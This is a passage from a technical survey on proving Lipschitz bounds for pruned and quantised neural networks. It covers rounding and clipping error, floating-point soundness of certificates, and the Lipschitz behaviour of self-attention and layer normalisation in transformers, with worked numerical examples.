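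The bound is exact for a network with one neuron per layer, positive weights and a positive input, so no smaller formula in the same quantities can hold for every network. Shamrai reports no experiments, so it is unknown how loose the bound is for a real controller. The extension to several pruned layers is unsound because it adds the single-layer bounds using the reference norm for every layer. In the one-neuron example, this gives a bound of 0.20, but the true shift is 0.21. Using the pruned norm for each layer already pruned fixes this.

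The slope of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, reaches about 1.13, though the paper also lists it among the functions with slope at most 1. A sound bound therefore needs an extra factor of about 1.13 at every GELU layer, and over twelve layers these factors multiply to about 4.

### Bounds for quantised weights

Elthakeb, Pilligundla and colleagues (2019), in *Divide and Conquer*, use a Lipschitz bound to justify a training method. They cut a trained network into sections, train a quantised copy of each to reproduce the original section's activations, then join the copies. Because they train the copies separately, later sections could amplify the errors of earlier ones.

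They assume that layer $i$ has Lipschitz constant $L_i$ and that quantising it changes its output by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on any input. The accumulated error is

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{m}L_j\Big)\varepsilon_i,$$

and they prove that the outputs of the two networks differ by at most $3\Delta$. The factor of 3 is unnecessary. Because $\varepsilon_i$ holds for every input, it also holds for the compressed activations, and the mirror version then gives $\Delta$ itself.

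Their theorem about decisions is stricter still. When the input does not change, it requires $5\Delta < 1/2$, or $\Delta < 0.1$, for a network that outputs probabilities. It also assumes that the reference network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite logits. Under that assumption the margin is 1, so the Euclidean margin rule needs only $\Delta < 0.71$.

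Elthakeb and colleagues report that a 20-layer image classifier with ternary weights kept 92.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.60% at full precision. This supports the training method but doesn't test the bound, because they don't compare $\Delta$ with the measured difference between the networks. They note that ordinary training usually produces layer constants of at least 1, which can make their product grow exponentially, and they recommend keeping the constants below 1.

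Yahyati and colleagues use the mirror version to explain which layers of a network need more bits. Their method, counterfactual-faithful quantisation, trains the quantised network to preserve decisions at the points its recommendations lead to. They assume a Lipschitz constant for each layer, a limit on the activation norms near such a point, and no clipping of the weights. Without clipping, each extra bit for a layer roughly halves its rounding step and therefore its term in the sum.

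To minimise the sum for a fixed total number of bits, a layer should get one more bit per weight than another if its errors matter twice as much, and one fewer if it has twice as many weights. This rule uses average sensitivities and treats bit widths as continuous, so it can guide bit allocation but does not certify the classifier's decisions.

To test the margin condition, they estimated the logit change by comparing the two networks directly, which leaves the tightness of the layer bound untested. On ADULT, 71% of recommendations passed the test under a quantisation method chosen for accuracy and 86% under their own, and no passing recommendation failed after quantisation. When the logit change comes from the very point being tested, the algebra guarantees this result. The recommendations that did not pass are more informative: only 42% and 36% of them failed, so the margin condition rejected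 many that survived. (The second figure is doubtful, since 36% of the remaining 14% is 5.0%, while they report an overall failure rate of 6.1%.)

### Ways to tighten the bound

For a known input, the simplest way to tighten the bound is to calculate $\|E_ku_{k-1}\|$ directly from measured activations instead of bounding it by a product of two norms. The bound still grows with depth because the Lipschitz constants of the later layers multiply this error.

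Error measurements on a sample do not necessarily hold for other inputs. *FeTa* (Pitas, Davies and Vandergheynst, 2018) extends a pruned layer's largest error on the training set to new inputs by adding a term for the distance to the nearest training example. Its formula adds squared errors, which gives too small a bound. Suppose compression reduces a single weight from 1 to 0.5. The error is 5 at a training activation of 10 and 5.5 at a new activation of 11. The squared error at the new activation is therefore 30.25, but the formula's bound is 26.25. Adding the errors before squaring them gives a valid bound of 5 + (1 + 0.5) × 1 = 6.5 on the unsquared error.

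Local Lipschitz constants can reduce the factor by which a layer multiplies the error. If a ReLU's input is negative in the original network and the shift is too small to make it positive, the ReLU outputs zero in both networks, and its row of the weight matrix can be left out. Suppose a layer has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the first ReLU's input is −1 in the original network. If the incoming shift is at most 0.14 and the layer's own weights are unchanged, that input moves by at most 0.28 and stays negative, so the layer's constant falls from 2 to 0.5.

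A local Lipschitz constant is valid only if its region contains both networks' activations, so the proof has to go through the layers in order. The bound proved for the previous layer sets the size of the region, and the local constant over that region then gives a bound on the next layer's shift. If the region grows large enough for many ReLUs to switch on or off, the local constant may be no smaller than the global one.

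A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem whose constraints involve whole matrices, can bound several layers together. For any two inputs to a ReLU, let $\Delta z$ be the change in its input and $\Delta a$ the change in its output. The output moves in the same direction as the input and by no more, so $\Delta a(\Delta z - \Delta a) \ge 0$. The program combines these inequalities for all the neurons, each with its own non-negative weight. For a network $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, it looks for the smallest $K$ and a diagonal matrix $T$ of non-negative weights such that

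$$\begin{pmatrix} -K^2I & W_1^{\top}T \\ TW_1 & W_2^{\top}W_2 - 2T \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that multiplying the matrix on both sides by the same vector never gives a positive value. Any $K$ that satisfies the condition is a valid global Lipschitz constant. For the pair $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$, choosing $T = \mathrm{diag}(0.25, 4)$ gives the true constant, $K = 1$, while the product bound gives 4.

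A Lipschitz constant of this kind can replace the product of norms after layer $k$ in the bound for a compressed network, but this requires solving an optimization program for each starting layer. The matrix grows with the number of neurons, which limits the method to fairly small networks. A related program can consider the reference and compressed networks together and bound their difference directly.

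### Why a sampled constant is not a certificate

Sampling gradients takes much less computation than solving such a program. The smallest valid Lipschitz constant of a smooth function over a convex region is the largest length of its gradient there. Weng and colleagues extend this result to ReLU networks using slopes in each direction. Their CLEVER score estimates the largest gradient length by applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to sampled gradients.

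The largest gradient in a sample cannot exceed the largest in the region, so using it directly as the Lipschitz constant gives a value that is too small or, at best, exact. Extrapolating from the sample can raise the estimate, but is not guaranteed to raise it enough.

Sampled gradients can miss a narrow steep section. Suppose the chosen class leads by 1.2 and the activations move a distance of 1 in some direction. The lead falls with slope 1, except between 0.50 and 0.51, where it falls with slope 100. One hundred random samples along this line all miss the steep section about 37% of the time. Every sampled gradient is then 1, so a statistical fit has no variation from which to infer a larger value. The estimated safe distance is the full length of 1, but the decision changes at 0.507. The true Lipschitz constant of 100 certifies a distance of only 0.012.

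The layer constants that Elthakeb and colleagues calculate have the same defect, because they are the largest ratios of output change to input change among the pairs of inputs tried. Yahyati and colleagues also sample points near a recommendation to find the largest logit change, and state that the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Such estimates can rank networks or show that a proven bound is loose, and a single gradient above a proposed constant is enough to refute it.

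## Rounding and clipping as failures of the smoothness assumption

The layer-by-layer bound adds the error from rounding activations as a separate term, because rounding is a step function and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Two inputs on either side of a threshold

On a grid with step 0.1, the activations 0.0499 and 0.0501 round to 0 and 0.1, so rounding increases the gap between them by a factor of 500, from 0.0002 to 0.1. For 0.049999 and 0.050001, the factor is 50,000. No constant $K$ bounds this factor on a grid with step $s$, because two inputs on opposite sides of a rounding threshold can be less than $s/K$ apart and still round to values $s$ apart.

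Rounding's output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An estimate based on sampled gradients, such as the CLEVER score, would assign a Lipschitz constant of zero to a network that rounds its activations, which implies that no shift can change a decision.

The jumps do have a limited size. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2024) includes a proof that two numbers less than one step apart round to values at most one step apart. More generally, if $q$ is the rounding function and neither number falls outside the grid's range,

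$$|q(u) - q(v)| \le |u - v| + s.$$

The extra $s$ remains no matter how close $u$ and $v$ are. If the comparison is with a reference network that doesn't round, the extra term is only $s/2$, because only one of the two numbers moves to the grid.

### The cost of half a step

Rounding with step size $s$ moves each activation by at most $s/2$, so the Euclidean norm of the rounding error across $d$ activations is at most $\tfrac{s}{2}\sqrt{d}$. For 4,096 activations and a step size of 0.01, this is 0.005 × 64 = 0.32. A linear probe whose weight vector has length 1 needs a margin above 0.32 to guarantee that this rounding alone won't change its decision.

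If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, their Euclidean norm would be about 0.18, and the probe's score would typically move by about 0.003. The bound on the score's movement is about 110 times larger because it assumes that every error has its maximum size and the most harmful sign. A certificate cannot simply assume independence, because the activations completely determine the rounding errors.

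A bound on the maximum norm avoids most of this penalty for a probe that uses only a few activations, but if the probe weights all 4,096 equally, the requirement is 0.32 again. Extra bits help every probe because each one roughly halves the step size, which offsets a fourfold increase in the number of activations.

### Values beyond the clipping range

Clipping never moves two numbers further apart, so it has Lipschitz constant 1, but it can break the half-step limit on error. If the grid ends at $c$ and an activation can reach $M$, the error can be as large as $M - c$. For example, if the grid ends at 10, an activation of 14 is clipped to 10. That error of 4 is more than twelve times 0.32, the bound on the combined error of all 4,096 activations.

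Yahyati and colleagues include an error term for each activation quantiser in their layerwise bound and suggest bounding that term using the step size and clipping threshold. Those two numbers are enough only if the proof also bounds the size of the activations. The largest activation in a calibration sample doesn't provide that bound.

Given a proven range for an activation, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, show how to treat rounding and clipping as a single operation. They measure activations in steps and look for the narrowest strip around a straight line that contains every possible output:

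$$q(u) \in [\lambda u + \mu - e,\; \lambda u + \mu + e].$$

If the activation's range lies inside the grid and crosses at least one rounding threshold, the line is $q = u$ and the error $e$ is half a step. If the range extends past the end of the grid, the line's slope falls below 1 and the error grows. For a grid from 0 to 15 and an activation between 0 and 30.5, the formula from Debbas and colleagues gives a slope of 1/2 and an error of 4 steps, eight times the error without clipping. They prove that no straight strip can be narrower, so a tighter bound requires either a tighter range for the activation or a shape other than a strip.

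### A step size that depends on the input

Dynamic quantisation avoids clipping by fitting the grid to the activations at run time. In the 8-bit version that Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantamination*, the step is

$$s = \frac{\max(u) - \min(u)}{255}.$$

If the activations run from −1 to 1, the step is 0.0078 and each rounding error is at most 0.0039. If one activation rises to 100 and another falls to −100, the step becomes 0.78 and each error can be as large as 0.39. The other activations haven't changed, but any smaller than 0.39 in magnitude now round to zero. Over 4,096 activations, the bound on the Euclidean norm of the rounding error rises from 0.25 to 25.

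Half a rounding step is at most 1/255 of the layer's largest absolute activation. A proof over a region of inputs can therefore replace the fixed step with an upper bound on the largest absolute activation anywhere in the region. This is sound, but a single possible outlier raises the error bound for every activation in the layer.

The outlier may come from someone else's input, because servers usually process several requests together in a batch. *Per-tensor* quantisation computes one range for the whole batch, while *per-token* quantisation computes one for each token. Foerster and colleagues found that most 8-bit integer modes in language-model servers use per-token ranges by default. Per-tensor ranges are the default in PyTorch, in ONNX Runtime and in one 8-bit floating-point mode of the server vLLM. Under a per-tensor range, the same input can produce different activations depending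 on what else is in the batch. The compressed network is then no longer a function of its input alone, so a certificate has to fix the whole batch or limit how much the other inputs can widen the range. Per-token ranges remove this dependence, although an outlier can still coarsen the grid for its own token.

Decisions can change even when a classifier processes one text at a time. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained text classifiers from scratch and ran them on single texts, once with an 8-bit scale fixed in advance and once with a scale recomputed at run time. Among classifiers that choose the class under which the text is most probable, 4 of 192 labels changed and one score moved by 0.84. No labels changed among classifiers built on BERT, a language model with a separate classification layer. The counts are small, but they fit the margin condition because,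 across the study, changes to the arithmetic alone altered a label only when the two leading classes were nearly tied.

### How badly dynamic quantisation can fail

Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, searched for the worst case. In their system, a small policy network chooses how many bits each layer's activations receive for each image, within a fixed total. They trained classifiers and policies together on photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. Some pairs learned to preserve the classifier's decisions after quantisation, while others learned to change them even though the classifier stayed accurate at full precision.

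With ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the robust and fragile versions were almost indistinguishable before quantisation, at 88.17% and 88.09% accuracy. Frank and Ardis then tested every combination of classifier and policy with the same total number of bits:

| Classifier | Robust policy | Random bit widths | Harmful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 87.92% | 87.79% | 87.68% |
| Trained to be robust | 87.95% | 88.06% | 87.71% |
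| Trained to be fragile | 87.08% | 82.50% | 63.70% |

Only the fragile classifier under the harmful policy lost 24 points. The starting network lost at most 0.35 points under any policy. The experiment shows that such failures exist and that full-precision accuracy may not reveal them, but it does not estimate how often ordinary training produces them.

The failures were concentrated in a few layers, and quantising just one critical layer caused a large drop. In the fragile ResNet-18, two late layers had many more activations at or near zero after quantisation. Frank and Ardis suggest that this collapse is more likely when activations have a long tail, with mostly small values and a few large outliers. They propose setting the scale from a percentile of the activations instead of the extremes. This gives the small activations a finer grid but clips the outliers, so the half-step limit no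 longer applies to them.

### Pruned weights and pruned activations

Pruning weights doesn't create jumps in a ReLU network's output. The pruned weight matrices still have finite spectral norms, so the network is still Lipschitz.

Some methods speed up language models by setting activations to zero, so that the computer can skip the weights those activations would have multiplied. *ActTail* (2026) keeps the $K$ activations with the largest magnitudes before each matrix multiplication, while an earlier method, TEAL, keeps those whose magnitudes are above a threshold. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) lets the number kept vary from token to token. These methods choose which activations to keep for each input, and a tiny change in the input can alter the choice.

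Suppose a layer keeps the larger of two activations, 1.000 and 0.999, and sets the other to zero, giving (1, 0). If the second activation rises by 0.002, the result becomes (0, 1.001). If the next layer multiplies the two by 10 and −10 and adds them, its output drops from 10 to about −10. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, point out that this jump can be arbitrarily large, because the next layer's weights for the two activations can differ by any amount. They used the discontinuity to deprive attackers of a usable gradient, and proved that the wider a randomly initialised layer is, the smaller the change needed to alter which activations survive. ReLU also discards values but causes no jump, because a value's contribution shrinks to zero before ReLU discards it.

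The repair is again an additive term, equal to the norm of the discarded activations. Discarding $n$ activations smaller than a threshold $t$ causes an error of at most $t\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the $K$ largest of $d$ activations causes an error of at most

$$\sqrt{1 - K/d}\;\|u\|_2,$$

because the discarded ones are the smallest and cannot make up more than their share of the squared length. Keeping half of them can therefore cause an error of up to 71% of the activation vector's length. The bound is exact when all the activations have the same size, and much too large when a few dominate. For a known input, a developer can measure the discarded part directly.

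*Soft thresholding* avoids the jump by subtracting $t$ from the size of every surviving activation, so that values shrink to zero gradually. It has Lipschitz constant 1, but it also changes the activations that survive. *ELAS* (2026) compared the two approaches while training language models to use two of every four activations. Keeping the two largest worked best, and a soft-thresholding method originally designed for weights failed to converge on larger models. Although *ELAS* tested training rather than compression of a finished network, its results suggest that soft thresholding may not always be a suitable replacement.

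### Floating-point arithmetic

Even when a network is uncompressed, the computer running it rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number its format can represent. Murray argues that the executed network is therefore not a Lipschitz function either, since rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. Proofs of input robustness usually assume exact arithmetic.

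Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, expected rounding error to matter little for networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants. They estimated that each layer introduces an error of about $10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, which later layers amplify only a little, and they thought certifiers could track it efficiently.

Murray tested whether the looseness of Lipschitz bounds already absorbs these errors. The tests used three image classifiers and a certifier with a formal proof of correctness for exact arithmetic. A search moved from a test image across the decision boundary, then narrowed in on the boundary to find two inputs that the network classifies differently even though the certificate for one covers the other. It produced 30 such pairs for each classifier in each number format, at these distances:

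| Format | Largest relative rounding error per operation | Distance between the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 32-bit | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 16-bit | $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |

People normally certify these classifiers at much larger distances, from 0.141 to 0.3. At those distances, an attack restricted to ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates for the 32-bit networks. This supports Voráček and Hein's expectation for normally trained networks, although a failed search does not prove that none exist. Murray also shows that someone who controls the weights can choose them so that some ordinary test images receive false certificates at these distances. On three such classifiers, the attack refuted 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of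 the certificates.

To restore soundness, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far the executed activations can depart from the exact ones. If $D_k$ limits this departure after layer $k$, then

$$D_k = \alpha_k D_{k-1} + \beta_k .$$

The factor $\alpha_k$ is close to the layer's spectral norm at ordinary precision, and $\beta_k$ covers the layer's own rounding. Unlike the fixed half-step, $\beta_k$ grows with the size of the activations, because floating-point errors are roughly proportional to the numbers involved. A certificate requires a margin that covers the usual Lipschitz term and the rounding errors at both the tested input and any other input in the region. The certifier must also prove that no number becomes too large for the format. The bound holds for any order in which the software adds the products.

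This bound is sound but stricter than necessary. Murray therefore also tried a version that runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, measures the 32-bit network's departure from it, and replaces worst-case activation norms with limits based on measured ones. For networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, these are the shares of test inputs that were both certified and correctly classified:

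| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding bound | Bound with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

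The CIFAR-10 classifier loses more than half of its certified accuracy under the worst-case bound, while the EMNIST-ByClass classifier, which has the same hidden layers, loses less than one point. The difference comes mainly from the size of the inputs, because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the Lipschitz term grows with the certified distance. The norm is about 207 times that distance for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. On CIFAR-10, the average allowance for rounding was slightly larger than the average Lipschitz term. Width matters less. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.42 to 5.93 points, and measurements recovered about four-fifths of that loss.

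Accounting for rounding eliminated no certificates at 64 bits, but the method produced none at 16 bits. For a sum of $n$ products, the method allows for a relative error of $(1+u)^n - 1$, where $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.0002 at 32 bits and 3.5 at 16 bits, so at 16 bits the possible error exceeds the sum of the products' absolute values.

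The 16-bit result matters for compression because language models with 4-bit weights often keep 16-bit activations. However, Murray's analysis assumes that the computer also adds the products in 16 bits, whereas some accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits. Murray leaves modelling such hardware to future work and expects it to make certification possible at lower precision.

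## Attention and normalisation in transformers

The layer-by-layer bounds so far cover layers that multiply by a matrix and apply ReLU. Language models and many image classifiers are *transformers*, which also contain self-attention and normalisation layers. An attention layer multiplies its inputs by one another, and a normalisation layer divides by a number that can be close to zero, so neither has a Lipschitz constant that a developer can compute from a single weight matrix. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes networks built from standard layers as Lipschitz, "attention layers aside".

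### How self-attention works

A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one for each token. Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them, multiplied by a learned matrix $V$:

$$y_i = V\sum_{j} P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^{\top}A^{\top}x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(x_i^{\top}A^{\top}x_k)}.$$

The matrix $A$ combines two more learned matrices, the query and key matrices, with a fixed scaling factor. The number $x_i^{\top}A^{\top}x_j$ is token $i$'s score for token $j$. The formula for $P_{ij}$, called *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A token whose score is far above the others receives nearly all the weight.

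Models that generate text use *masked* attention, in which each token averages only over itself and earlier tokens. Most transformers run several attention computations, called *heads*, in parallel and combine the results. A *residual connection* then adds the layer's input to its output.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, where some earlier work had used 1. Attention as a whole is harder to bound because each score is a product of two tokens, and the resulting weights then multiply the tokens again.

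Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that no constant holds for this kind of attention over all inputs. Their proof considers a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are zero, so it gives every token the same weight and its output is the plain average. A small movement of this token makes the scores unequal. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster the weights change, and the further each change in weight moves the average. If the tokens are single numbers, $V = 1$ and $A = a$, the derivative of this output with respect to its own token is

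$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The variance has no upper limit, so the derivative has none either.

For example, let $a = 1$ and let the tokens be 0, 100 and −100. The first output is 0. If the first token moves to 0.01, its scores become about 0, 1 and −1, its weights become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and its output rises to about 57.5. With the outer tokens at ±1,000, the derivative would be a hundred times larger. Kim and colleagues also show that adding offsets to the queries and keys does not solve the problem.

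Unlike rounding, attention has no true jumps in its output. Its derivative is finite at every point, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, argue that restricting inputs to such a region is a minor limitation in practice, because a language model has only finitely many possible inputs. However, the constant may still be far too large to certify anything.

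### Local bounds and the length of the text

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if every token has Euclidean norm at most $R$, one attention head has Lipschitz constant at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

The size of a shift is the Euclidean norm of all the tokens' entries together. The bound for masked attention has $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$. If $\|V\|$, $\|A\|$ and $R$ are all 1, the unmasked bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000, so it grows with the square root of the length. Increasing $R$ from 1 to 10 raises the 100-token bound to about 3,470.

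The square root appears when one token receives most of the attention. If that token moves by 1, all $n$ outputs may each move by about 1, for a total movement of about $\sqrt{n}$ in Euclidean norm. If instead all the tokens are identical and $V$ is the identity matrix, the local constant is 1 for any sequence length.

The growth has to stop eventually, because another bound does not depend on $n$ at all. Castin and colleagues derive it from work by Geshkovski and colleagues that treats the tokens as a probability distribution:

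$$\|V\|\,(1 + 3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

With all three quantities equal to 1, this bound is 29.6, which is smaller than the square-root bound for any text of more than 58 tokens. At $R = 10$ it is about $10^{89}$. Castin and colleagues show that the worst case keeps growing as $\sqrt{n}$ up to a length of about $e^{2R^2\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. On real text, they found that $R^2\gamma$ is roughly 100 to 1,000 in the language models BERT and GPT-2. The growth would therefore stop only beyond about $10^{87}$ tokens, so the square-root bound is the relevant one for real texts.

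Compression, however, alters every token's activations, whereas the worst case needs a shift concentrated in one token. It can therefore help to measure a shift by the largest movement of any single token. Let $\delta_j$ be the shift of token $j$ and $m_i = \sum_j P_{ij}x_j$ the weighted average for token $i$. To first order, using the derivative that Castin and colleagues write out, $y_i$ changes by

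$$V\sum_j P_{ij}\delta_j + V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j - m_i)\,x_i^{\top}A^{\top}\delta_j + V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_j^{\top}A\,\delta_i.$$

If no token moves by more than $r$, the first term is at most $\|V\|r$. Each of the others is at most $\|V\|\|A\|R^2r$, because the weighted spread of the tokens around their average cannot exceed $R$. In this norm, the Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

$$\|V\|\,(1 + 2\|A\|R^2)$$

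for a text of any length. With $\|V\| = \|A\| = 1$, it is 3 for $R = 1$ and 201 for $R = 10$. It also suits a probe that averages over tokens, since the average shift is never longer than the largest one.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues calculated the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles. The full matrix of derivatives would have been too large to store, so they found its spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying vectors by it.

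On real text, the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ in BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2. If that rate held for longer texts, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the constant by about 3, compared with 10 at the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{n}$. The constant grew at the worst-case rate on inputs constructed with one token in one place and all the others together in another. These constructed tokens were about as long as real ones in BERT, but had to be more than three times as long in the random GPT-2.

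In trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$. This does not contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed $R$. Castin and colleagues suggest that the length of this model's token vectors is correlated with the length of the text.

These are derivatives at individual inputs, so like other sampled gradients they cannot certify a region. A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues, included in the review by Luo and colleagues, uses the actual attention weights and shows why real inputs can be less sensitive than the worst case. The part of the bound that comes from changes in the weights contains the spectral norm of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, where $p$ is the list of weights for one token. This norm is 0.5 when two tokens are weighted equally and about 0.02 when their weights are 0.99 and 0.01. A certificate based on this bound would also need to limit how much the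 weights can change within the region.

### Layer normalisation

Most transformers normalise each token's vector before or after attention. *Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of the token's activations and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}} + b.$$

The lists $g$ and $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The small constant $\epsilon$, often 0.00001, prevents division by zero.

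This layer supplies the bound $R$ that attention needs. If every entry of $g$ is 1 and $b$ is zero, the normalised vector of $d$ activations has norm at most $\sqrt{d}$ for any text. This limit is 27.7 for BERT and GPT-2, which have 768 activations per token. Other learned values of $g$ and $b$ change the limit but do not remove it. Normalisation with a positive $\epsilon$, followed by attention, therefore has a global Lipschitz constant. This is consistent with the theorem of Kim and colleagues, which is about attention on its own.

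Normalisation has a large constant of its own, however. Ignoring $g$, it multiplies a small shift by at most $1/\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}$, which depends on how much the token's activations vary:

| Standard deviation of the token's activations | Largest factor for a small shift, $\epsilon = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 302 |
| 0 | 316 |

The global constant is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or about 316, and a token comes close to it only if its activations are almost equal. In a twelve-block transformer with two normalisation layers per block, the 24 layers would contribute a factor of $10^{60}$ to a product bound.

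With $\epsilon = 0$, normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two activations $1+t$ and $1-t$ normalise to $(1, -1)$ for any positive $t$ and to $(-1, 1)$ for any negative $t$, so an arbitrarily small change can reverse the output. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that the official code of LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to be Lipschitz, sets $\epsilon$ to zero in one of its normalisations, which may make a bound impossible.

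How close real activations come to the worst case is not well established. Castin and colleagues measured attention after normalisation, so their constants don't include the effect of normalisation. Newhouse and colleagues recorded a largest activation of 148,480 in an ordinary transformer with 145 million parameters. If a normalisation layer receives such a value, it shrinks shifts in that token instead of enlarging them. But other tokens could still have activations that are nearly equal to one another.

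For a known input, a developer can avoid the worst case. If the reference token has standard deviation $s$ and its shift has Euclidean norm at most $r$, the compressed token's standard deviation is at least $s - r/\sqrt{d}$. Replacing $s$ with this smaller value in the factor above gives a valid bound on the norm of the normalised shift. With $d = 768$, $s = 1$ and $r = 1$, this bound is 1.04, compared with 316 from the global constant.

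### Transformers built to have a bound

Kim and colleagues propose *L2 attention*, which replaces the score with minus the squared distance between the two tokens' query and key vectors, up to a scaling factor. A distant token then receives almost no weight. In the example with tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the first token would attend almost entirely to itself, and moving it by 0.01 would barely change its weights. A very long text can still contain so many distant tokens that their tiny weights add up, so the Lipschitz constant depends on the number of tokens $n$. It grows at most as $\log n$ when the shifts in input and output are measured by their largest entry, and as $\sqrt{n}\log n$ in the Euclidean norm.

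The proof that L2 attention is Lipschitz requires the query and key matrices to be identical, and Kim and colleagues show that L2 attention with arbitrary, different matrices is not Lipschitz. If compression software stores the two matrices separately and rounds them with different step sizes, they will no longer match and the guarantee no longer applies. A model also has to be trained with L2 attention, so a developer cannot add it afterwards to certify an existing model.

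Newhouse and colleagues keep dot-product scores but constrain everything around them. They remove layer normalisation, divide the scores by the dimension of the query vectors instead of its square root, and divide GELU by its largest slope. After every training step, they limit the norms of the weight matrices. They also change the residual connection, because adding a block with Lipschitz constant 1 to its own input can double the constant at every layer. In a network with $N$ layers, they use

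$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

which has constant 1 if the block does. Their bound first limits the size of the activations at each layer and then uses these limits to bound the attention constants.

The results show how much accuracy a small bound costs. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that a 145-million-parameter model predicts correctly on internet text:

| Proven Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed | Training tokens |
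|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 71 | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary transformer) | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |

A Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ guarantees that the output moves by less than 1 only if the input moves by less than $10^{-264}$, so the bound is vacuous. It is probably also very loose, since the activations stay small. Smaller activations could make quantisation easier by reducing the outliers that force a coarser quantisation grid, but Newhouse and colleagues leave this to future work.

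Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks, because it measures shifts by the root mean square of a token's entries, which doesn't reflect the number of logits. If the input shift has root mean square 0.01, the bound allows the logits to shift by a root mean square of 0.1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is a Euclidean norm of about 22, and the Euclidean margin rule then requires a margin above 32. Using the pairwise weight differences of the last layer could reduce the required margin.

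Small transformers do better. A model with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be well tuned.

### Certification at a billion parameters

Murray mentions recent work that applies Lipschitz certification to billion-parameter models. The models in that work, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), are image classifiers without attention. Hu and colleagues considered transformers as a route to larger models but left attention out because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

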